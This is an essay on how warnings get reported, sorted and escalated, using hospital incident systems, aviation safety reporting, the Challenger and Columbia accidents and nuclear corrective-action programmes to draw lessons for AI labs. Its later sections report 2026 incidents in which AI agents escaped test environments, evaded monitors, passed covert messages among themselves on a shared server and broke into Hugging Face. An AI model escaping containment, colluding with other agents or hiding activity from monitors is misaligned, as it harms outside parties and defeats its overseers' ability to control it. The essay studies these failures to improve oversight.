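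Edmondson then surveyed 427 members of 51 teams at a manufacturing company for *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999). She proposed that people reveal an error if they believe that their colleagues won't reject them and that the team can do something useful with the information. These beliefs correspond roughly to b and p. Psychological safety alone accounted for 63 per cent of the differences between teams in how much members said they asked for help, discussed errors and sought feedback, but only 35 per cent when outside observers rated the same behaviour. The drop suggests that part of the first result arose because the same people rated both their team's psychological safety and its behaviour.

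A team's confidence in its own ability mattered less than psychological safety. Once Edmondson accounted for psychological safety, confidence did not significantly help explain the self-ratings, though it still helped explain the observers' ratings. Fear of colleagues' reactions therefore seems to matter more than doubt about the team's ability. But an engineer can be confident in her team and still doubt that executives will act.

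Psych Safety's summary of the study *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* describes a team that stained furniture parts. Members had once responded to criticism by looking for a fault to hold against the critic, but later they thanked anyone who pointed out a drip. The summary also stresses that one survey at one company cannot establish cause. Feeling safe may lead people to discuss errors, but discussing errors without bad consequences may also lead people to feel safe.

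In *Organizational Silence* (2000), Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued that managers who fear bad news and regard dissent as unhealthy create organisations in which staff come to believe that raising problems is both pointless and dangerous. The paper did not test this theory. In 2003 they and Patricia Hewlin published interviews with 40 employees, of whom 85 per cent recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. Silence is evidently common, but employees needed to recall only one occasion in their careers to be counted.

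### Events that nobody thinks to report

Fear may not explain most failures to report harm in hospitals. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), from the US health department's Office of Inspector General, compared patients' medical records with the hospitals' own incident reports. Doctors had already reviewed the records of a random sample of patients discharged in October 2008 who were on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans, and found 302 cases of harm. The hospitals answered questions about 293 of these, and their incident systems had captured 40, or 14 per cent. The systems had captured two of the 18 cases that ended in death or permanent disability.

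All 189 hospitals that replied had a reporting system, and Medicare required them to track harm to patients. But hospital accreditors said they did not examine how a hospital collected its reports unless they came across evidence of a problem, so c in the comparison above was close to zero.

Hospital administrators thought that staff had not considered 62 per cent of all the events reportable. Often nobody had made an obvious mistake, or the harm was a known side effect or happened frequently. Staff reported only one of 17 harms involving catheters, but they reported every fall. Falls are easy to recognise and a common focus of hospital safety work.

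Another 25 per cent of the events were of a kind staff usually reported. For these, the administrators suspected that staff had lacked time or assumed a colleague would report the event. If staff had reported all of them, the share of events reported would still have been only 38 per cent. These explanations come from managers, however, who may be more comfortable saying that nurses misunderstood the rules than that nurses were afraid. Some hospitals may also have failed to find old reports, which would make the 14 per cent too low.

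Some staff expected little to come of a report, and they had some reason to. Of the 40 captured events, 28 led to an investigation, but only five led to a change in policy.

Busy people also tend to fix a problem themselves and move on. When Anita Tucker and Edmondson observed 26 nurses at work, the nurses used a quick fix for 93 per cent of the failures they encountered. They told someone who might deal with the cause in only 7 per cent of cases. An engineer does the same thing when she closes the open connection and restarts her test without telling anyone that the model used it.

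If a model has cheated on tests five times this month, the sixth time will seem routine to engineers, as catheter infections do to nurses. The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended giving hospital staff a list of potentially reportable events, and a lab could give its engineers a similar list. It would help with behaviour that someone has foreseen but could do little for behaviour that nobody has seen before.

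### What pilots get for reporting

American aviation gives people an incentive to report safety problems. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way to Dulles Airport after the crew misunderstood a clearance. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told only its own pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

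The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). It asked NASA to run the system because people in aviation would not have trusted a body that could punish them, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains. NASA removes the names from reports and destroys the originals.

The FAA also offers limited immunity. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out the conditions under which someone who broke a rule avoids a fine or the suspension of a licence:

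- the breach was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person reported it to NASA within ten days of the breach, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The FAA may still record a violation, but for a pilot who meets these conditions, a report works like insurance in case the FAA finds out anyway. Immunity would be worth almost nothing if the FAA never caught anyone, so the voluntary system depends partly on mandatory flight rules and on an agency that enforces them. ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now generally receives more than 10,000.

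Airlines also run their own schemes under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). An employee files a report through the company, and a committee that includes the company and the FAA decides whether to accept it. If it does, the employee is exempt from FAA enforcement, but the employer may still require counselling or training, according to *Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP)*, an aviation reference article. Since 2018, the law has presumed that a voluntary report qualifies for acceptance, according to the FAA's *Acceptance of Voluntarily Provided Safety Information*.

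ASAP also handles hesitation sensibly. The FAA's guidance for these schemes, *AC 120-66C* (2020), gives the committee discretion over late reports, but lateness does not count if the employee is the only source. If the committee rejected such reports for being late, others in the same position would keep quiet, and nobody would learn of the event.

An AI engineer has no licence to lose, so the FAA's bargain has no direct equivalent for her. She is more likely to worry about her team lead, bonus or reputation, and only her employer can promise not to hold her own mistake against her if she reports it promptly. ASAP is the closer model because the employer takes part in it. But unions help run ASAP, and Wei and Heim note that unions barely exist in the AI industry. Without a union involved, the engineer would have to trust the company to keep its promise, or use an anonymous channel.

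Immunity and a trusted recipient may still not be enough. NASA runs a similar system for railways, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part. Some of the 23 withdrew because they thought the system was ineffective.

### When the number of reports rises

A lab that makes reporting easier will probably record more incidents, because the number of reports depends on both how many incidents occur and what share of them staff report. If incidents fall from 200 to 100 while the share reported rises from 10 to 40 per cent, the number of reports doubles from 20 to 40. An executive who judged managers by that number would punish those who had reduced incidents and encouraged reporting, and managers could lower it most quickly by discouraging reports.

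A fall in the number of reports is also hard to interpret. Monthly reports from members of the Air Charter Safety Foundation fell from 210 in January to 146 in June, according to its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025). The foundation thought that the season, better safety and lower participation might all have contributed. In its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, it said it planned to check whether "Reporting Fatigue" was a factor.

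ASRS reports fell by 39 per cent in 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet. Dividing reports by flights would correct for that, and a lab could divide by test runs or hours of agent activity. Even then, the rate would not show what share of events people had reported. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, another reference article, warns against treating ASRS counts as valid statistics.

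A lab needs a second count of events that doesn't depend on staff reports. It can get one from its logs, much as Edmondson's study used patients' charts. In a hypothetical lab, staff report 60 events in a year. Reviewers check a random third of the logs and find 50 events, of which staff had reported 20. That is 40 per cent, which suggests about 150 events in all (60 ÷ 0.4). The next year staff report 96 events, and reviewers find 40 in their sample, of which staff had reported 32, or 80 per cent. The estimated total has therefore fallen by 20 per cent, to 120, although reports have risen by 60 per cent.

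This method assumes that reviewers are equally likely to find an event whether or not staff reported it. But the events that stand out to engineers will probably stand out to reviewers too, which makes the estimated total too low. Neither group will count an event that the model has concealed from both.

Other signs can help, although none is conclusive alone.

| What to check | If staff are reporting more | If danger has grown |
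|---|---|---|
| Random sample of logs | About as many events as before, more of them already reported | More events than before |
| Seriousness | Mostly near misses and minor events account for the rise | Serious events rise too |
| Events that nobody can overlook, such as an outage | Little change | More of them |
| Source of the extra reports | Teams that used to report nothing | Teams that always reported |

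The seriousness of reported incidents can help show how much goes unreported, because most incidents do no harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. A lab that receives only reports of serious incidents is probably missing most incidents.

### Mandatory and voluntary systems

In the nine industries that Wei and Heim examined, mandatory reporting generally covers severe harm. Hospitals must report the worst incidents to state agencies, and airlines must report certain accidents and collisions. Voluntary systems more often collect near misses, which by one estimate occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events.

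This division makes sense because one kind of event is easier to detect than the other. A crash or a death leaves evidence, so a regulator has a good chance of catching a company that fails to report it. A near miss may leave no trace except in the memory of the person who saw it, in which case a penalty for not reporting it is mostly unenforceable.

Companies also tend to report only what the wording of a mandatory rule covers. Some American states did not require companies to report a data breach if the stolen data were encrypted. Wei and Heim cite research showing that companies then failed to report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key.

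Voluntary reporting can reveal problems that no rule-maker thought of, but only when people are willing to report them. If Edmondson is right, the teams with the most to hide may report the least. A lab that relied on voluntary reports could easily conclude that a team was safe when its members were afraid to speak up.

Many industries therefore run both kinds of system. In aviation, regulators run some systems and bodies with no power to punish run others, so a pilot can describe a near miss to NASA while the airline reports a collision to the FAA. Wei and Heim doubt that aviation's voluntary model would work as well for AI. Competition makes developers reluctant to share information, and the harms from general-purpose models spread across many industries. A regulator that works closely with the companies might also start to serve their interests.

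Their doubts mostly concern reports that leave the company. Internally, a lab could require reports of events that leave a record, such as severe automatic alerts, and invite reports of everything else with a promise not to punish honest mistakes. A rule to "report anything unusual" works mostly as an invitation, even if it sounds mandatory, because nobody can check whether staff obey it.

### What AI engineers have said

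Nobody appears to have compared an AI lab's logs with its staff's reports, as the HHS Office of Inspector General did with hospital records. The available evidence comes from what engineers have told researchers and journalists.

David Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 21 for *It's About Power* (2023). Participants' concerns ranged from simple bugs to doubts about whether their industry should exist. Many recognised a problem but lacked the power to resolve it, and insecure jobs and company incentives held them back. The study covered software work in general, including non-profits and contractors, and predates the incidents of 2025 and 2026. Well-paid engineers at a frontier developer may find another job more easily, though they may also have more money at stake.

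A New York Times article that The Irish Times republished in September 2026 draws on more recent accounts from a dozen employees at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. After Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, publicly resigned over the dangers of AI, one colleague wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Staff had been discussing their worries in office channels and encrypted chats and at private dinners.

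These employees had recognised a danger and told one another about it. A private chat carries little risk of embarrassment, but it may not include anyone who can stop the work. Their worries were also mostly general. It is probably easier to tell friends that the industry is moving too fast than to report that a particular colleague's experiment broke the rules, so a lab with many outspoken critics could still receive few incident reports.

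After Coxon resigned, some employees urged top executives to pause development, and researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind voiced their fears publicly. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which lobbies for AI regulation, said people had been scared of seeming "too alarmist". Perhaps the first person to speak made it less embarrassing for others to do so. But Leahy doesn't work at a lab, and OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July had already given staff a stronger reason to speak.

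Critics often say that AI labs reward building over caution. The article offers some indirect support. Many of the employees who met after the July incident agreed that companies were building AI too quickly, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were planning to sell shares to the public within a year. Under this pressure, an engineer may feel that even a day's delay is hard to justify. But the article does not cover bonuses or promotions, which would be better evidence of how labs treat an engineer who spends that day investigating an odd log.

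How these accounts were collected also limits what they can show. Widder and colleagues heard from people who had concerns to describe, and the dozen employees were willing to talk to reporters in the week a colleague publicly resigned. Both methods favour people who are worried and prepared to say so. An engineer who sees the overnight log, assumes it shows a network fault and closes it would appear in neither group. If labs resemble hospitals, such engineers may be more common than the worried ones.

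## How warnings are sorted and passed up

Once the engineer has reported her overnight test, someone else has to decide how serious it is and whether to tell anyone senior. The report may not reach senior staff in time, even if nobody wants to hide it. A manager may settle the matter himself, or the report may wait behind thousands of others until it no longer matters.

The best records of managers settling a warning too early come from NASA's two space shuttle accidents, because investigators questioned the people involved and published their testimony, memos and emails. Both times, engineers warned of the danger before the crew died.

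### Challenger

*Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the boosters, which Morton Thiokol built for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and the second was supposed to hold if the first failed. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, found warnings about the rings going back nine years.

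In 1977 a pressure test showed the joint opening when it should have closed. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He then drafted two memos to a more senior engineer, and a branch chief signed and sent them in January 1978 and January 1979. The Commission found no reply to either, and Thiokol apparently never received them.

Nobody had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings, but one came back from the second shuttle flight, in 1981, burned to a depth of 0.053 inches. Marshall did not give the damage a tracking number, and nobody mentioned it at the top-level review for the next flight. As the damage recurred, Thiokol and NASA began to calculate how much of a ring could burn away before it stopped sealing. In 1984 they predicted a worst case of 0.090 inches. A ring in a test had still sealed after losing 0.095 inches, which left a margin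 of about 5 per cent. A year later, a ring in another joint lost 0.171 inches, more than twice the maximum that the latest model predicted.

The warnings also became weaker as they moved up. After a flight in January 1985 at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far, an 18-page analysis for a review at Marshall included a warning that cold made leaks more likely. By the headquarters review the next month, the analysis had shrunk to one chart that did not mention temperature. The chart described the risk as acceptable, partly because of the backup ring, though NASA had officially stopped counting that ring as a backup in 1982.

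In July 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the shuttle boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, formally restricted launches because of problems with the O-rings. He then waived the restriction for six flights in a row, and the officials above him who approved launches did not know about it. That December Thiokol, which made the boosters, asked Marshall to stop tracking the O-ring problem. Five days before the Challenger launch, while managers were still considering the request, staff wrongly marked the problem as closed, so the final reviews had no open item to discuss.

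On 27 January the forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). Thiokol's engineers phoned Marshall that afternoon. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager there, thought they wanted a delay and suggested telling Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme. Lovingood's boss, Stanley Reinartz, heard only "questions and issues" in the same call and decided not to tell Aldrich. Both men gave these accounts in testimony to the Rogers Commission.

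In a second call that evening, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Bob Lund, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F. Roger Boisjoly, one of his engineers, described the jet-black soot he had seen between the rings after the cold flight a year earlier. Someone replied that a flight at 75°F had produced soot too. When NASA staff asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he could not. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it.

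Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about 30. Boisjoly and a colleague kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice-president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers decided to recommend launching. When the call resumed, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

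Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening it found itself trying to prove that they would fail. Reversing the burden of proof can change a decision without changing anyone's view of the facts. Suppose the engineers think there is a 30 per cent chance of failure. The flight is called off if those who want to launch must be 95 per cent sure that it is safe, but goes ahead if those who want to stop it must be 95 per cent sure that it will fail. For any estimate between 5 and 95 per cent, the outcome depends on which side has to prove its case.

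Better numbers were available, but the managers had looked only at flights with damaged rings, which showed no pattern between 53°F and 75°F. When the Commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. An AI lab that keeps records only of runs that went wrong could miss a pattern in the same way.

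Late that night, Mulloy telephoned Aldrich to say that rough seas might keep ships from recovering the boosters. A written launch rule required them to discuss that. No launch rule covered the temperature of the rings, so Mulloy considered the argument with Thiokol settled at his own level and did not mention it. Aldrich later testified that he had not known of Thiokol's objections, as did the launch director and the headquarters official in charge of space flight.

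The Commission thought it highly unlikely that these officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. The officials said much the same, but almost anyone would say that after seven deaths, so their statements are weak evidence. The evidence about who told whom is stronger because several witnesses and written records support it.

### Columbia

The day after *Columbia*'s launch in January 2003, engineers reviewing film saw a large piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank hit the left wing. They telephoned senior managers and emailed a clip to hundreds of people. Unlike at *Challenger*, the people in charge heard about the problem early, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had recorded the strike as no threat to safety on the first afternoon, before any analysis had started. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth two weeks later, killing another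 crew of seven.

NASA's procedures called for a "Tiger Team" with defined duties to examine such an unusual event. The right engineers met, but as a "Debris Assessment Team", which those procedures did not cover. No programme manager led it, and its only guidance was a deadline for its results.

The team wanted a military satellite or telescope to photograph the wing. Its co-chair, Rodney Rocha, sent the request through his engineering department instead of the flight's managers, so the managers took it as something the engineers would like rather than something the mission needed. The next day another manager asked the Defense Department for help, but Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, had the request stopped. Rocha's colleagues took this as a refusal of their own request, although it was partly a response to an earlier one from the engineers who had reviewed the film.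 In all, the Board counted three requests for images and eight missed opportunities to discover the damage.

The engineers had to prove that the wing was in danger before managers would seek a photograph, but they needed the photograph to prove it. The Board contrasted this with NASA's usual rule, which required engineers to prove that a situation was safe.

The engineers also weakened their own warning. They estimated the damage with a program called Crater, which NASA had tested on debris about 400 times smaller than the foam. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the heat-resistant tiles, but the engineers discounted the result because the program usually overestimated damage. On 24 January the managers heard that there was no safety issue, and hardly anyone discussed how uncertain the analysis was. Another engineer, who simulated landings with two flat tyres, sent his favourable results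 to a wide group but shared the worst ones only with his managers and a few colleagues.

The shuttle programme's safety staff should have provided an independent check, but *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) reports that they often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even when they had tools for a fuller assessment.

Schedule pressure probably contributed. NASA headquarters had set 19 February 2004 as the launch date for an important part of the space station and sent managers a screen saver that counted down to it. Most of Ham's questions about the foam concerned its effect on the next flight. Senior managers denied undue pressure, but the Board found the workforce's account more convincing.

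### Normalisation of deviance and structural secrecy

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the *Challenger* decision for a decade and named two of these processes. One of them, normalisation of deviance, is the gradual process by which people come to accept as normal something that once violated their own standards. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history, gives the O-rings and the foam as the main examples. The Board's *History As Cause* (2003) notes that foam may have come off on every mission. When foam broke off the same part of the tank three months before *Columbia*'s launch, managers recorded it as an "action" rather than the more serious "in-flight anomaly".

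A few safe flights are weak evidence that a fault is tolerable, even though each one seems to confirm it. If a damaged O-ring destroyed the shuttle one time in ten, seven flights with damaged rings would still all return safely 48 per cent of the time (0.9⁷). If an AI lab's model has escaped its test environment seven times without causing harm, that is equally weak evidence that an eighth escape would be harmless.

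Structural secrecy is the way an organisation's structure keeps knowledge from the people who need it, even when nobody is hiding anything. Specialists cannot judge one another's work, and each layer of management shortens what it passes on, as when the 18 pages became one chart. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), which summarises Vaughan's book for hospital safety staff, puts more of the blame on separate groups that kept their knowledge to themselves. The engineers at Marshall and Thiokol did speak up, so encouraging people to speak up cannot solve this problem.

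Critics think Vaughan was too kind to the managers when she argued that they mostly followed NASA's rules as they understood them. Charles Perrow, who doubted that complex systems could be made reliable, objected in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that her emphasis on culture left out power. Thiokol's managers had overruled engineers who objected openly. The Rogers Commission had taken a similar view, concluding that Thiokol changed its position to accommodate a major customer. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the Commission believed that the managers knew, or should have known, about the danger. Vaughan's account seems to explain the years of flying with damaged rings better than the evening before the launch, when the engineers clearly did not regard the risk as normal.

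The *Columbia* Board's agreement with Vaughan is also weaker support than it seems, because she largely wrote the chapter that applies her ideas. Both analyses trace causes back from a disaster. Every organisation that runs complicated machinery accepts some faults, mostly without harm, and two accidents cannot show how often accepting them leads to serious harm.

### Corrective action in nuclear plants

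Nuclear plants try to keep reported problems from being overlooked. In the United States, federal rules require them to identify and correct faults promptly. If a fault is significant, the operator must also find its cause, prevent a repeat and tell the appropriate levels of management. Plants meet these requirements through a corrective action programme.

Suppose a worker at a plant sees a damp patch under a pump. She files a short condition report and does not have to show that the leak is dangerous. The threshold is so low that a plant can collect thousands of these reports a year. A supervisor checks at once whether the pump can still do its job. A screening group then gives the report a severity grade, a named owner and a deadline. A minor fault may need only a repair, while a serious one requires a formal search for the root cause and a later check that the fix worked. Government inspectors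 stationed at the plant also read the reports.

Under such a system, someone would have been assigned to answer Leon Ray's first memo by a set date. *Columbia*'s engineers had a deadline, but no manager had to act on their request for photographs.

The low threshold can bring in more reports than staff can handle. If 8,000 reports arrive in a year and staff can close only 7,600, the backlog grows by 400. Once it reaches 2,000, a new report waits about three months (2,000 ÷ 7,600 of a year) unless someone moves it forward. Managers who have to reduce the backlog may close a report once someone promises a repair, before it is made. In the 2010s the American industry encouraged plants to remove minor items from these programmes because those items were drawing attention away from safety.

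A plant's staff can also complete every stage and still misjudge the problem. At Davis-Besse in Ohio, a cracked nozzle on top of the reactor leaked cooling water containing boric acid. The acid ate through about six inches of steel. When workers found the hole in March 2002, only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick held back the pressure.

Staff had already reported the signs in 2000, in condition reports about rust-coloured acid deposits on the reactor. Rust was also clogging the filters of radiation monitors, and workers eventually had to change them every day or two. But joints above the reactor had leaked harmlessly before, and staff assumed that these leaks explained the acid. FirstEnergy, which owned the plant, later concluded that its staff had graded such reports too low and treated symptoms instead of causes, and that its managers had put production first.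 A Nuclear Regulatory Commission task force found that the damage was preventable and that the commission had failed to connect facts it already had.

The Davis-Besse case suggests that a severity grade should be easy to reopen. Each filter change was a minor job, but someone who reviewed a year of them together might have asked where the rust was coming from. Davis-Besse is only one plant, though, and nobody can count the accidents that corrective action programmes have prevented.

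### Too many alerts

AI labs face a larger volume of warnings because both people and automated monitors report problems. Suppose a lab carries out 200,000 model runs, of which 1,000 (0.5 per cent) are problematic. A monitor catches 95 per cent of these but also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 199,000 runs. It produces 950 real alerts and 3,980 false ones, so only about 19 per cent of its 4,930 alerts are real.

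If each alert takes 20 minutes to check, one person would need about 41 working weeks to check them all. Perhaps ten of the real alerts concern something grave. A reviewer would then see one grave case in every 493 alerts and might well expect the next one to be harmless.

The lab could change the monitor in several ways:

| Monitor | Alerts | Share that are real | Problematic runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
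| Catches 95% and wrongly flags 2% | 4,930 | 19% | 50 |
| Catches 100% and wrongly flags 2% | 4,980 | 20% | 0 |
| Catches 95% and wrongly flags 0.2% | 1,348 | 70% | 50 |
| Catches 80% and wrongly flags 0.5% | 1,795 | 45% | 200 |

Catching every problematic run hardly affects the reviewers' work, because nearly all the false alerts come from ordinary runs, which are far more common. Reducing false alerts helps far more, but the easiest way to do that is to make the monitor less sensitive, as in the last row, which quadruples the number of problematic runs it misses.

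These figures are invented, but the labs' real numbers appear to be large. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The incidents included escapes from test environments and attempts to avoid monitors. Her unnamed sources said that some attempts had failed, that most incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm and that the total could grow.

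This figure includes some incidents from tests in which staff were trying to make a model misbehave, so it is not a count of accidents. Companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. Anthropic disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs in one set of experiments, where it could not complete the task any other way. At that rate, 200,000 such runs would produce 3,000 attempts that staff had provoked. The same behaviour during ordinary work would be far more alarming, so an alert needs to include what the model was supposed to be doing.

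OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's review of incidents had been slower than he wanted, partly because staff had to understand "petabytes of agent activity logs", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. The queue may also get longer. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI had said on 16 September that it would now report and investigate misalignment, meaning cases in which a model acts against people's intentions. That gives staff a low threshold for reporting, as in a nuclear plant, but it will help only if the company can sort the reports.

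### Severity, deadlines and the power to stop

OpenAI's public description of its incident plan does not give severity levels, so the scheme below is hypothetical. It shows the decisions a lab has to make in advance.

| Level | Example | First decision due | If nobody decides in time | Who may restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model reaches an outside system or evades a monitor | 30 minutes | The run stops | A safety officer outside the project, in writing |
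| 2 | A model gets past one barrier but a second one holds | One day | The run stops | A safety reviewer, after checking the fix |
| 3 | A model behaves in a way that nobody can explain | One week | The run continues and the report goes to a more senior person | The team lead, if someone has stopped the run |
| 4 | A model misbehaves in a test designed to provoke it | None | The run continues and staff count the event | Not needed |

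The engineer's overnight test would be level 1 because the model reached the internet, even if it did nothing there. Grading an event by what it could have led to helps prevent the mistake NASA made with the foam. Repetition should also raise the level. At NASA, repetition lowered it, because damage within the range seen on earlier flights no longer counted as an anomaly.

The deadlines apply only to a first decision. An investigator may need weeks to learn why a model did something, but can usually decide within a day whether to keep it running in the meantime. If a lab demanded a full explanation first, it would probably get a rushed one.

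Whether an unanswered alert should stop a run depends on how often alerts are real. Let q be the chance that an alert is real, L the harm that a pause would prevent and C the cost of the pause. Pausing is worthwhile if

q × L > C

With q at 0.19, a pause is justified only if the harm it could prevent is a little over five times the loss from pausing. That is plausible when a model may be breaking into another company, but less so when it has produced an odd file. Stopping for all 4,930 alerts would interrupt about one run in 40, mostly unnecessarily, and engineers would soon look for ways around the monitor. Automatic stops therefore make sense only at the higher alert levels. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for its most severe alerts does roughly this.

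Managers can mistake silence in a meeting for agreement. When Reinartz asked before the *Challenger* launch whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke, so he could report agreement even though several engineers on the line thought the launch was dangerous. One participant in the *Challenger* hearings complained of people who had voted "maybe" or not at all, and said that the process should make people "take stands and you should have a record of it", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. A lab could ask each reviewer to write "stop", "continue" or "don't know" before the most senior person speaks, and send the answers up with the decision. An executive could read ten such answers in a minute and see whether the engineers disagreed with their managers.

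The person on call also needs the authority and the technical means to stop a run. On 20 September 2026, one of OpenAI's monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes of a model getting past a network filter, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. Better sorting would have made little difference, because the alert reached a person quickly. Regular drills might have revealed that the automatic stop was faulty.

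Restarting needs a stricter rule than stopping, because a mistaken restart can repeat the accident, while a mistaken stop usually just delays work. Mulloy could both impose and waive the restriction on shuttle launches, and he was also responsible for having the boosters ready on time. A lab could give the restart decision to someone with no stake in the project's deadline, make each waiver expire after one run, and send every waiver to the executive who approves launches. After the September incident, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and told Mills that it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. That condition does not specify who will judge whether the company has met it.

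## What staff saw and what leaders knew in the AI incidents of 2026

OpenAI had already had to decide whether to restart tests in July 2026. On 5 July its staff found signs that someone had taken over a server that its cybersecurity tests relied on. The AI agents being tested, which are models that can take actions on a computer, had taken it over. Staff rebuilt the server and resumed the tests on 7 July, and within a week agents in those tests had broken into Hugging Face. Some employees had seen related behaviour since late May, but the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know what it meant.

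The 2026 incidents are the closest thing to direct evidence of how warnings are passed on inside an AI lab. But nearly everything known about the staff comes from OpenAI, which published a technical report and a blog post on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, came out the same day and mainly covers what the agents did. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and saw almost nothing from before 7 July. OpenAI chose the dates, and OpenAI's own investigation was outside the scope of METR's.

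OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. It also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions. The report therefore cannot confirm OpenAI's account of what employees knew.

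### From the first sighting to the break-in

OpenAI meant most agents to work in isolation, but they shared a server for installing software, and in May some began using it to leave messages for one another. Some also reached the internet during tasks that did not allow it. An internal team observed both behaviours in late May. OpenAI's blog post does not say whether the team told anyone.

On 27 June a security monitor flagged unusual network activity. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and found that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. This may have seemed reasonable because the agents' task was to attack software, which made an alert about hacking easy to dismiss.

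The agents' activity overloaded the server on 4 July, and responders found the takeover the next day. They revoked credentials and blocked the known route in. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the server's software, about the flaw the agents had exploited. But the technical report says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or how significant the agents' communication was. On-call responders had worked this out eight days earlier.

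The rebuild happened to erase the message board. By 8 July agents had made a new one and regained internet access through a different flaw. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the new board, and they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed at the time.

Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July another internal alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate the company's agents, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the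 company had gone a week without knowing that its agents were responsible.

Stopping the models also took time. Staff began shutting down the tests soon after the alert, and by 23 July they had reported shutting down all work involving that family of models. Then they found another version, which they shut down on 29 July. People need an accurate list of where a model is running, as well as the authority to stop it.

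### Which steps failed

The table sets these events against the six steps a warning must survive.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What happened next | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team had seen agents exchange messages and reach the internet | Training and tests continued | Unclear: recognised, reported or passed up |
| 27 June | Responders knew about the message board | On-call staff let the run continue | Sorted correctly |
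| 5–7 July | Leaders knew about the server takeover but not the message board | Staff made repairs and the tests resumed | Passed up |
| 8–18 July | Apparently nobody knew about the new activity | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Noticed |
| 19–20 July | Staff investigated an alert and made the connection | OpenAI stopped the tests | None, but the breach was over |

A stronger duty to report would probably have changed nothing on 27 June, because the people who sort warnings already understood what the agents were doing but misjudged how much it mattered. They needed a rule to treat any communication by agents that should be isolated as serious, whatever its content.

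The failure in early July resembles the one before *Challenger*, when the officials who approved the launch did not know about the engineers' objections. OpenAI's leaders knew only that a server had a flaw, and they acted sensibly on that. If they had known about the messages, they might have asked whether the agents would find another way out. The agents that did so on 8 July had trained during the weeks when the earlier message board and internet access were available, and repairing the server could not undo that training. According to OpenAI, unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model.

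OpenAI's two documents differ slightly over how much blame the company accepts. The blog post says that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but the technical report says only that they "could have". Neither says who had those signals or what stopped them from acting.

### The new escalation rules

OpenAI is adding rules for misalignment to its existing incident plan. According to its technical report, severity levels will determine which behaviours staff must escalate, such as attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised communication between agents. The team had seen both of these in late May.

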